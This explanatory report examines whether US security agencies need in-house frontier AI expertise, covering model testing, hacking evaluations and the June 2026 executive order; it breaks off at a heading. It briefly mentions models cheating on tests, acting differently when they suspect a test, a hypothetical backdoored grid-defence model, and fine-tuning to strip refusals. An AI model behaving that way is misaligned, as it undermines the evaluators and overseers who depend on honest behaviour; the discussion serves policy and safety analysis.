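# Whether National Security Agencies Need In-House Frontier AI Expertise

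## What frontier AI expertise is, what agencies use it for and who has it

National security agencies are the parts of a government that defend the country, spy on its rivals and guard its secrets. In the United States they include the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. All of them now have to deal with AI models that private companies build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading American models, the best of which can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Agencies usually want to use such models and also worry about what an enemy will do with them.

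People disagree about how much an agency has to understand frontier AI for itself. It could employ researchers who can study how a frontier model works internally, or ask the companies, a civilian testing body or outside advisers. This became a practical question in the United States in June 2026. Under an executive order of that month, the NSA's director determines which new models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technologists in federal offices.

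### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that led the field in early 2025 is no longer one at the end of 2026, and a tester who has worked with nothing newer will probably misjudge its successors.

The main product of training is a very large file of numbers called the weights, which are adjusted over and over until the model's output is good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, study its inner workings or train it further, for instance to remove the company's safeguards. A customer who only rents access sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so American government testers could examine it as closely as they liked, but with an unreleased American model they see only what the company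 agrees to show them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, the model answers a fixed set of questions and is scored on how many it gets right. In more elaborate kinds, it is given a computer and a mock network to break into. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, describes evaluations as a way to assess and compare models' performance on different tasks. A small unit within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models for the government. NIST has also published draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", or how much more people can achieve with a model's help than without it.

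The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In AI, it refers to two activities that people often treat as one. Testers may attack the model itself, for example by persuading it to ignore its safeguards, or they may use the model to attack something else to learn what an enemy could do with it.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task when simply asked may succeed with better instructions, the right tools, fifty attempts instead of one, or further training. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from poor testing, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell which.

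### Using, testing and building

"AI expertise" is a loose phrase, and some of the disagreement about whether agencies have enough of it comes from people meaning different skills.

Using a model well is the most common kind of frontier AI expertise and the easiest to teach. An intelligence analyst has this skill if they can get a model to summarize a thousand foreign documents and know which parts of the summary to check. An agency learns little from this skill about what others could do with the same model.

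Testing demands more, because the tester has to design a task that measures what it is meant to measure, get the model to make a proper attempt, notice when it has cheated, and explain what the result means for something like a power company's defenses. This work takes several kinds of specialists. For CAISI, NIST recruits software engineers, AI research engineers, research scientists, cyber experts, biologists and researchers in measurement methods.

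Building means training a model, or changing an existing one by training it further. Full-scale building happens almost entirely inside AI companies because it takes enormous amounts of computing power. Building overlaps with testing, though, because a tester who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights has to do some of the same work on a smaller scale.

The most detailed breakdown of these skills is in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) of whom the US government would need in an AI emergency. It sorts these people into eight groups. One group evaluates and red-teams models, another removes hidden backdoors and secures weights, and another traces contaminated training data. The others are researchers who develop ways to understand and control models, engineers who can retrain a model or shut it down, specialists in the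 behavior of many models acting together, people who defend applications against abuse, and people who check security controls against standards. No group is made up of people who are merely good at using AI. LawAI's interviewees also stressed that few people have world-class knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology. Without such people, specialists in the two fields struggle to understand each other, and developing a shared technical language takes longer than most crises last.

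### Six tasks for a security agency

The most visible task is judging whether a new model is too dangerous to release, or to release abroad. Somebody in government may have to decide this within days of a company finishing the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The AI policy outlet Transformer reported in July, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that CAISI appears to have tested Mythos only days before the model went offline. The test results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

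Agencies also have to track foreign AI. A Chinese company's published scores are partly advertising, so agencies have to run its model to find out what it can do. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, and its list of work for 2026 includes GLM-5.3, the successor Z.ai released in August. NIST (2026) named the strategic competition with China as one of CAISI's main areas of work. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, sets the priorities for collecting and analyzing information on foreign models.

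Agencies also use frontier AI expertise when buying a model, because they have to judge whether it works, what it adds over its rivals and whether it is safe to connect to secret systems. The NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, even though the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, has been trying since February to block Anthropic as a supplier and has argued in court that the company's tools threaten national security. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would have been an impartial source for NSA managers who wanted to know whether that objection had any technical substance.

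Protecting models from theft requires knowing how a company stores and serves its weights and who can reach them. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy on its premises or in its systems, and that the FBI arrested the man. Catching spies is traditional work for a security service, but working out what a spy could have copied, and what it would be worth to a rival developer, is less so. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA to help willing companies vet staff, run joint red-team exercises and secure data centers.

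In October, NSA (2026) and several partner agencies issued guidance recommending ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) does something significant that its user did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system. LawAI describes a hypothetical but plausible case that shows more fully what the work might involve. Several operators of the American power grid rely on an AI system to detect intruders. The power flow starts to fluctuate, but the system reports no problems and no longer flags a kind of probe that it used to catch. A week earlier, a hostile state known for its cyberweapons invaded an American ally. The operators suspect a backdoor in the model, but they find no malware and cannot switch the system off without disrupting the grid. Someone has to examine the model itself quickly, which ordinary network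 defenders are not trained to do.

Finally, leaders need advice. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force asked for a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes the force as a group of four senior officials with no statutory authority. The government already faced a harder question. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause this research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed that account, although *NSA is teaming up with AI companies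 to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had made such a request. Under either account, someone had to advise the White House on how close the research was to threatening encryption, which required assessing unpublished mathematics.

### Who has the skill now

LawAI's researchers interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and concluded that the overwhelming majority of American AI talent works outside the federal government. The biggest concentration is in AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security alone. The companies are reluctant to give details, and many of their researchers are not US citizens, which generally rules them out for classified work.

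The names of the government's AI offices have become confusing. In the autumn of 2026 the administration began to say "super intelligence" for what others call AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. The press still uses the old names, and Axios was still writing "CAISI" in December.

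The NSA started its AI Security Center in September 2023, with China and Russia in mind (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). The center protects the AI that runs on national security systems and at defense contractors, and works with companies and universities to find weaknesses. The NSA's public page about the center, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, mentions decades of experience and exceptional talent but doesn't give the number of staff, and LawAI could not estimate it. VandeHei's figure of tens of thousands of people at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, includes soldiers, civilians and contractors of every sort, so it doesn't show how many could test a frontier model.

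In September 2026 the NSA began reorganizing into five "mission centers", including one for AI with its own chief. People familiar with the plan expected all five to be fully working by January. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that nobody had yet decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The AI Security Center, the agency's best-known AI group, is part of that body, so its place in the new structure is unclear.

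CAISI is the only American body for which a usable headcount is available. LawAI put its staff at slightly over 20 in late 2025, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was on the staff in July 2026. CAISI has lost people since LawAI's count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions departures and calls the center tiny. In October, the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

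The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories may be the government's least noticed centers of AI expertise. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have secret facilities and staff with deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological threats. Some of the laboratories also run the government's largest supercomputers, and according to Horizon, they were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. One of LawAI's interviewees thought that the laboratories have more AI expertise than people generally realize and are less short of staff than other agencies. LawAI found no precise figures for the number of AI researchers at the laboratories or at any of the government's other centers of AI talent.

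Britain's civilian AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Based on LawAI's figure for CAISI, that would be more than 60 people, though the two numbers come from different dates and the true total may be much higher. AISI has close ties to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as its interim director.

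Some frontier AI expertise is in federally funded research centers, which are private nonprofits that do long-term research for the US government under special contract rules. RAND and MITRE are the best known in this field. Their staff often already have security clearances and their contracts are in place, so LawAI considers them probably the quickest source of help in an emergency, though too small to be enough by themselves. Universities and small nonprofits such as Redwood Research also have some expertise.

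This account is rough, and the government does not have a much better one. LawAI's interviewees knew of no complete list of AI security specialists with clearances, and said that agencies often cannot see what skills other agencies have. Federal auditors found in 2023 that the Pentagon had serious trouble identifying its own AI workforce. Headcounts also go out of date quickly. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and some had left by the time LawAI wrote.

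### Which American agency is competent?

Sources disagree about which federal agency has the most frontier AI expertise. VandeHei wrote in December 2026 that only the NSA has the technical ability and staff to red-team top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Five months earlier, Transformer had reported that CAISI, though small, is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. One of LawAI's interviewees called CAISI the leading group in the US government for assessing AI.

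Neither outlet says whose judgment it is reporting. VandeHei's sentence also joins two abilities that need not go together. The NSA plausibly knows more than any other agency about codes and break-ins, and Horizon also credits it with some of the deepest cyber talent in government, but its staff may not be able to get the full ability out of an unfamiliar model. In 2025, one interviewee told LawAI that the government's cyber agencies had an acute shortage of staff who could manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity, though the NSA may have hired since.

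Transformer points out a weak spot in CAISI's reputation. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Even a very good team of about 20 people with a long list of duties might leave such a gap, so it is weak evidence about CAISI's skill and better evidence about how much a team of that size can do.

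The word "only" in VandeHei's claim is probably too strong. He reports in the same article that the companies took their encryption findings to CAISI as well as to the NSA, and according to Horizon, the AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, which suggests that CAISI has something to offer. The evidence better supports a more modest claim that the NSA has far more people and long experience with attack and defense, while CAISI has at least a few people with inside knowledge of frontier models. The number of such people at the NSA is secret, so outsiders can't settle the argument for now.

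### Where the expertise should sit

Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, supports building up the agency itself. He said its AI-focused reorganization was probably needed, but warned about its execution and a wave of retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, wants the United States to have a civilian institute that can do what Britain's does, and OpenAI has also argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a related option, a new federally funded research center that would work alongside CAISI.

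President Trump has leaned toward leaving the expertise with the companies and relying on their cooperation. In September 2026 he asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and his Director of National Intelligence may let them set up an industry body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. LawAI would keep much of the talent outside government until a crisis, in a reserve corps of vetted specialists who train together and serve short stints. The June memorandum orders the creation of a similar reserve, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve.

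## Testing a frontier model for security risks

The number of researchers an agency needs to employ depends partly on what testing a frontier model involves. Testing includes several kinds of work, only some of which require knowledge of state secrets. Testing for hacking ability is the best example, because the American rules of June 2026 concentrate on it and the British government has published detailed results.

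### Getting access to the model

Testers can reach a model in three ways. The first is the public interface, where they get what any customer gets, with the company's safeguards in place. If the model refuses to write an attack on a piece of software, the testers learn that the safeguards held that time, but very little about whether the model could have written the attack, which matters if a criminal finds a way around the safeguards.

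A version with fewer safeguards mostly solves this problem. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The third option, holding the weights, gives testers the most freedom and keeps their questions hidden from the company.

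Testing can require cleared staff mainly because some secrets must be kept from the company that built the model. If a tester asks a model on the company's servers to break into a copy of a military network, the test reveals what the network looks like to the company and any spy inside it. The model therefore has to run in a secure government facility, or the test has to leave out the secret. For tests without secrets, a contractor under a confidentiality agreement can use the same access to the model, whose weights the company already has.

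Testers also need the right version of a model. Companies save many versions during training, known as checkpoints, and a later one can be much stronger. In 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined scores from cyber tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, against two or three months for GPT-5.5. It suggested that the confusion arose partly because Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. An agency that tests an early checkpoint may be assessing a model that is never used outside the company.

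### Choosing threats and tasks

Next, testers have to turn a threat, such as a gang taking over a company's network, into a task with a clear end point. In "capture the flag" tasks, they hide a string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and a computer can check whether the model retrieved it. A "cyber range" is a more realistic test that uses a mock network of several machines, on which an attacker has to combine many steps. Biology and chemistry, which the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers, are harder to score because an expert usually has to judge whether the model's advice on a laboratory procedure would work.

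Companies and contractors employ good security engineers who can build hacking tasks from public knowledge, but secret targets require specialists with clearances. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report that the NSA is using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and measuring how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Only people with clearances could design the test on foreign networks or be allowed to read its results.

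Secret knowledge also helps testers decide which tasks are worth testing. If a foreign spy service can already do something without AI, a model that can do it too adds little to that service's power, though it might add a great deal to a criminal gang's.

### Elicitation

A model works through a long task by producing text, which developers count in tokens (pieces of words). Tokens cost money, so testers have to cap how many a model can use, and the cap can determine whether it completes the task. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compared the same models on the same tasks with small and large caps. Models solved about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only when the cap was 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks needed 50 million.

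The cap on how many tokens a model can use in a test affects the results enough to change what an official would conclude. Researchers estimated the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with a cap of 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so an agency that keeps last year's cap will underestimate new models by more each year without noticing.

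Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem greatest on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as hacking, where it can run code or try an attack to see if it succeeds.

Elicitation requires people who have spent a lot of time with recent models, but they don't usually need a clearance. The company that built the model has the most of these people, though a contractor can also do the work. The British AI Security Institute worked with Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, on the earlier research in its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which found that small token budgets hide what recent models can do.

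### Repeated attempts

Models are partly random, so the same model can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Ten attempts will therefore reveal the ability only about 18% of the time, while a hundred will reveal it about 87% of the time.

In general, if the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Better elicitation raises *p*. If better tools and a larger token budget raise it from 2% to 5% or 10%, the figures change as follows:

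| Success rate per attempt | Revealed by 1 attempt | By 10 attempts | By 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a model succeed at least once, testers need 149 attempts if its true success rate is 2%, but only 29 if the rate is 10%. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety because, at 95% confidence, they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

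The arithmetic holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, one attempt doesn't affect the next, and the chance is above zero. Poor elicitation can reduce that chance to zero. No model that the institute tested could finish its largest mock attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts at 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, and the testers would have had a precise but wrong estimate of the chance of success.

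Whether a 2% success rate is dangerous depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Someone attacking a server that nobody monitors can let a machine try a hundred times overnight, but on a closely monitored network, the first clumsy attempt may set off an alarm and end the attack. A company or contractor can supply the computing power and patience to run the attempts, but an evaluator needs a security clearance to know how closely defenders watch a particular classified network.

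### Comparison with human experts

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a measure of how hard the tasks are. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates how long each of its short hacking tasks would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. With these times, the institute can estimate, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

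The comparison is rough because only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for those six. Other experts might have been faster or slower.

Contractors can recruit experts and time them on ordinary tasks. Tasks that use classified information require experts with security clearances, who are scarcer and have other work to do, so a classified benchmark will probably have less data on human performance to compare models against than a public one.

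### Interpretation and the decision

Interpreting the results requires expertise in both AI and network security. An AI researcher can tell whether the model cheated, ran out of tokens or misunderstood the task, while a network defender can tell whether the mock network resembles a real one. Neither can do the other's part well, and only the defender is likely to need a clearance. Models now often treat a task as a possible test and may behave differently when they do, which makes the results harder to interpret.

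Officials must then decide what to do. Contractors and companies can advise them but can't answer to the public for the decision. Officials can ask the company to delay the release, give defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses first, or strengthen the safeguards, or they can do nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported in the spring of 2026 that officials were not blocking releases, though the reviews could shape how and when models came out.

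Restricting access to a model sometimes cuts off the agencies that test it. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June.

### The British test of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well the model could hack, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test's design and results.

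The first part used capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the two harder levels, each model had five runs, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task.

The second part used two cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the token limit, so its true ability was probably higher.

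The model failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery, such as that in power stations.

The institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

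Ten attempts is a small sample. If two models each had a true success rate of one half, their scores would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so a score of six against three is only modest evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at "The Last Ones". The completions of "Cooling Tower" are stronger evidence because no model had finished that range before. Ten attempts were enough for the main finding, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt but only about a 3% chance of failing all ten.

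The ranges were also easier than real targets in some ways. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

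The institute's short tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The institute is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to attacks.

Nothing in the published account depends on state secrets. Skilled civil servants or a good contractor could have done all the work it describes, given the right access to the model. An intelligence agency's knowledge would help most with the question the test left open, because the agency knows how its country's important networks are defended and how real attackers get past such defenses.

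### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The United States has taken a different approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system. CISA helps to protect civilian networks.

The order required them to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models exceed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director is not required to consult it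 about particular models.

The system is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer. Under the order, nothing in this part authorizes a compulsory license or permit for new models.

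An agency that starts designing tasks when the model arrives will spend most of the thirty days on that, so it needs the tasks, mock networks and human completion times ready in advance. It also needs people who can learn within days how an unfamiliar model behaves.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria. The criteria also won't go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. The firm expects that companies could come to feel they can't refuse to join a voluntary system, particularly if their competitors take part. Foreign developers may also worry about handing an unreleased product to an American spy agency.

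### How far the order has been put into practice

The agencies had until August 1. On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies.

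Some of its contents leaked within a day. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the company doesn't release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It apparently doesn't define either condition clearly. Several offices would take part in the review, during which the models would be kept in high-security environments with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This reduces the risk of testing the wrong checkpoint but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

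Secrecy about the White House's AI framework may keep some companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that firms the White House had not briefed would decline because they knew too little about the framework.

On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He described many conversations with the companies but did not name them or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model on the company's servers, run a copy inside a government facility or receive one for testing secret networks. These arrangements differ greatly for a tester, as the steps of a test show. Kosiba's remarks also did not establish that the pre-release program was fully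 working. Access to "all the models" would go beyond the framework, which leaves out models with published weights.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. A coalition of left- and right-leaning groups asked for publication, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still private on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain's institute, whose published tests depend on access to companies' models.

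The United States has a legal basis for testing, a completed framework and a director with the power to designate models. But outsiders have not seen any results and can't tell whether the NSA's tests are as thorough as the British ones or much weaker.

### Secret knowledge and secret tests

The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, but there is a serious case for it. A model's most dangerous ability may be breaking into a system whose design is secret. Only people who know the system can build a realistic copy for testing, and only people who read intelligence reports know which attacks an enemy is preparing. The NSA also knows of unpublished software flaws, which make excellent test material. A model can't have read about them in its training data, so finding one shows real skill.

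Publishing such tests would give attackers a list of weak points. Companies could also train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little.

Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this makes the system less credible, because no outside party with the right expertise can find errors. A critic quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) wanted the work to sit in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

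The British experience strengthens this reply. The most serious error in testing hacking ability has been setting the token cap too low. The British institute found the problem by varying the cap, and it published the figures so that other testers could correct theirs. Security clearances wouldn't prevent the same error in a secret benchmark, which would then produce reassuring scores that officials had no reason to doubt.

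The argument from secret knowledge therefore holds for a fairly small part of the work. Agencies need cleared people to choose some of the targets, build some of the tasks and judge what a result means for real networks, but the argument doesn't show that elicitation, statistics or human comparisons have to be secret. The NSA could keep its tasks classified and still publish how many attempts it makes, how many tokens it allows, what tools the model gets and how it timed its experts. An outside scientist could use those facts alone to spot a test too weak to find an ability that shows up in 2% of attempts. The order already allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

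Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the secret tasks were any good. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, as independent assessors. The agencies would keep the final say. The federation admits that another layer of review would take time and resources, but thinks this would be manageable. With a 30-day window, the assessors would probably have to check the benchmark before a model arrives and leave most of the testing to others.

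## How much model-building skill the testers need

Judging by the published account, the British testers of Mythos Preview did not need to have trained a model themselves. Some questions are harder to answer, such as what a thief could turn a stolen model into, or whether a model has a flaw that no test question reveals. The skills involved fall into rough levels, each mostly building on the ones before it.

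| Skill | What an agency can newly find out | Computing power | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model and giving it tools | What the model can do as its developer supplied it | An account with the company, or one large server for an open-weight model | A few engineers, plus subject experts |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | What someone who holds the weights could turn it into | One chip for a day or two (small model) to several servers (large one) | A few machine-learning engineers |
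| Examining internal workings | Signs of a backdoor, or of test awareness, that answers don't reveal | Somewhat more than running the model | A few specialist researchers |
| Training small models from scratch | What causes a trait, and whether a detection method works | Tens to hundreds of chip-hours per experiment | A small research group |
| Training a frontier model | How the newest methods behave at full size | Tens of millions of chip-hours | Hundreds of people |

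Nobody publishes standard staffing for this work, so the last column is a rough estimate.

### Prompting, and the evaluation of DeepSeek V4

Small choices affect test scores even at the lowest level. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a prompt from the developer that told the model to format its math answers as an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

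Running a large model requires powerful hardware but no experience training models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. In the compressed version that CAISI used, each weight takes about one byte, so the model takes roughly 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six chips, which fit in a standard eight-chip server.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, shows what a government can learn without the company's cooperation. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. The testers first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that they had set the model up correctly. Then they ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick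 ones that made the model look bad.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
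| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

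According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came mainly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the well-known tests, but some of those are also too easy to show which current models are better. Either way, an official who relied on DeepSeek's report would have thought China was six months closer to the United States than CAISI did.

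CAISI capped the hacking tasks at one million tokens (with some kinds of token counting more than others), a low limit compared with the British institute's later work. It also partly estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of tasks. The eight-month figure is therefore less certain for hacking than for the models' overall ability.

Testers lose some of this freedom when they don't have the weights. In July, CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their hacking tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They still found that it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

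### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Testers can use it to remove a model's refusals and then repeat the dangerous tasks. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The refusals may matter little for hacking, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. But the model declined some sensitive biology questions, and the assessment does not show how a version without refusals would have answered them.

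Further training can also make a model more capable. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and the two models have the same design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). GLM-5.3 improved through more extensive post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on an enormous amount of text. An agency that fine-tunes a model on hacking tasks can get an early idea of what such an upgrade might add, though it will rarely have as much computing power or data as the developer.

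### Examining a model's internal workings

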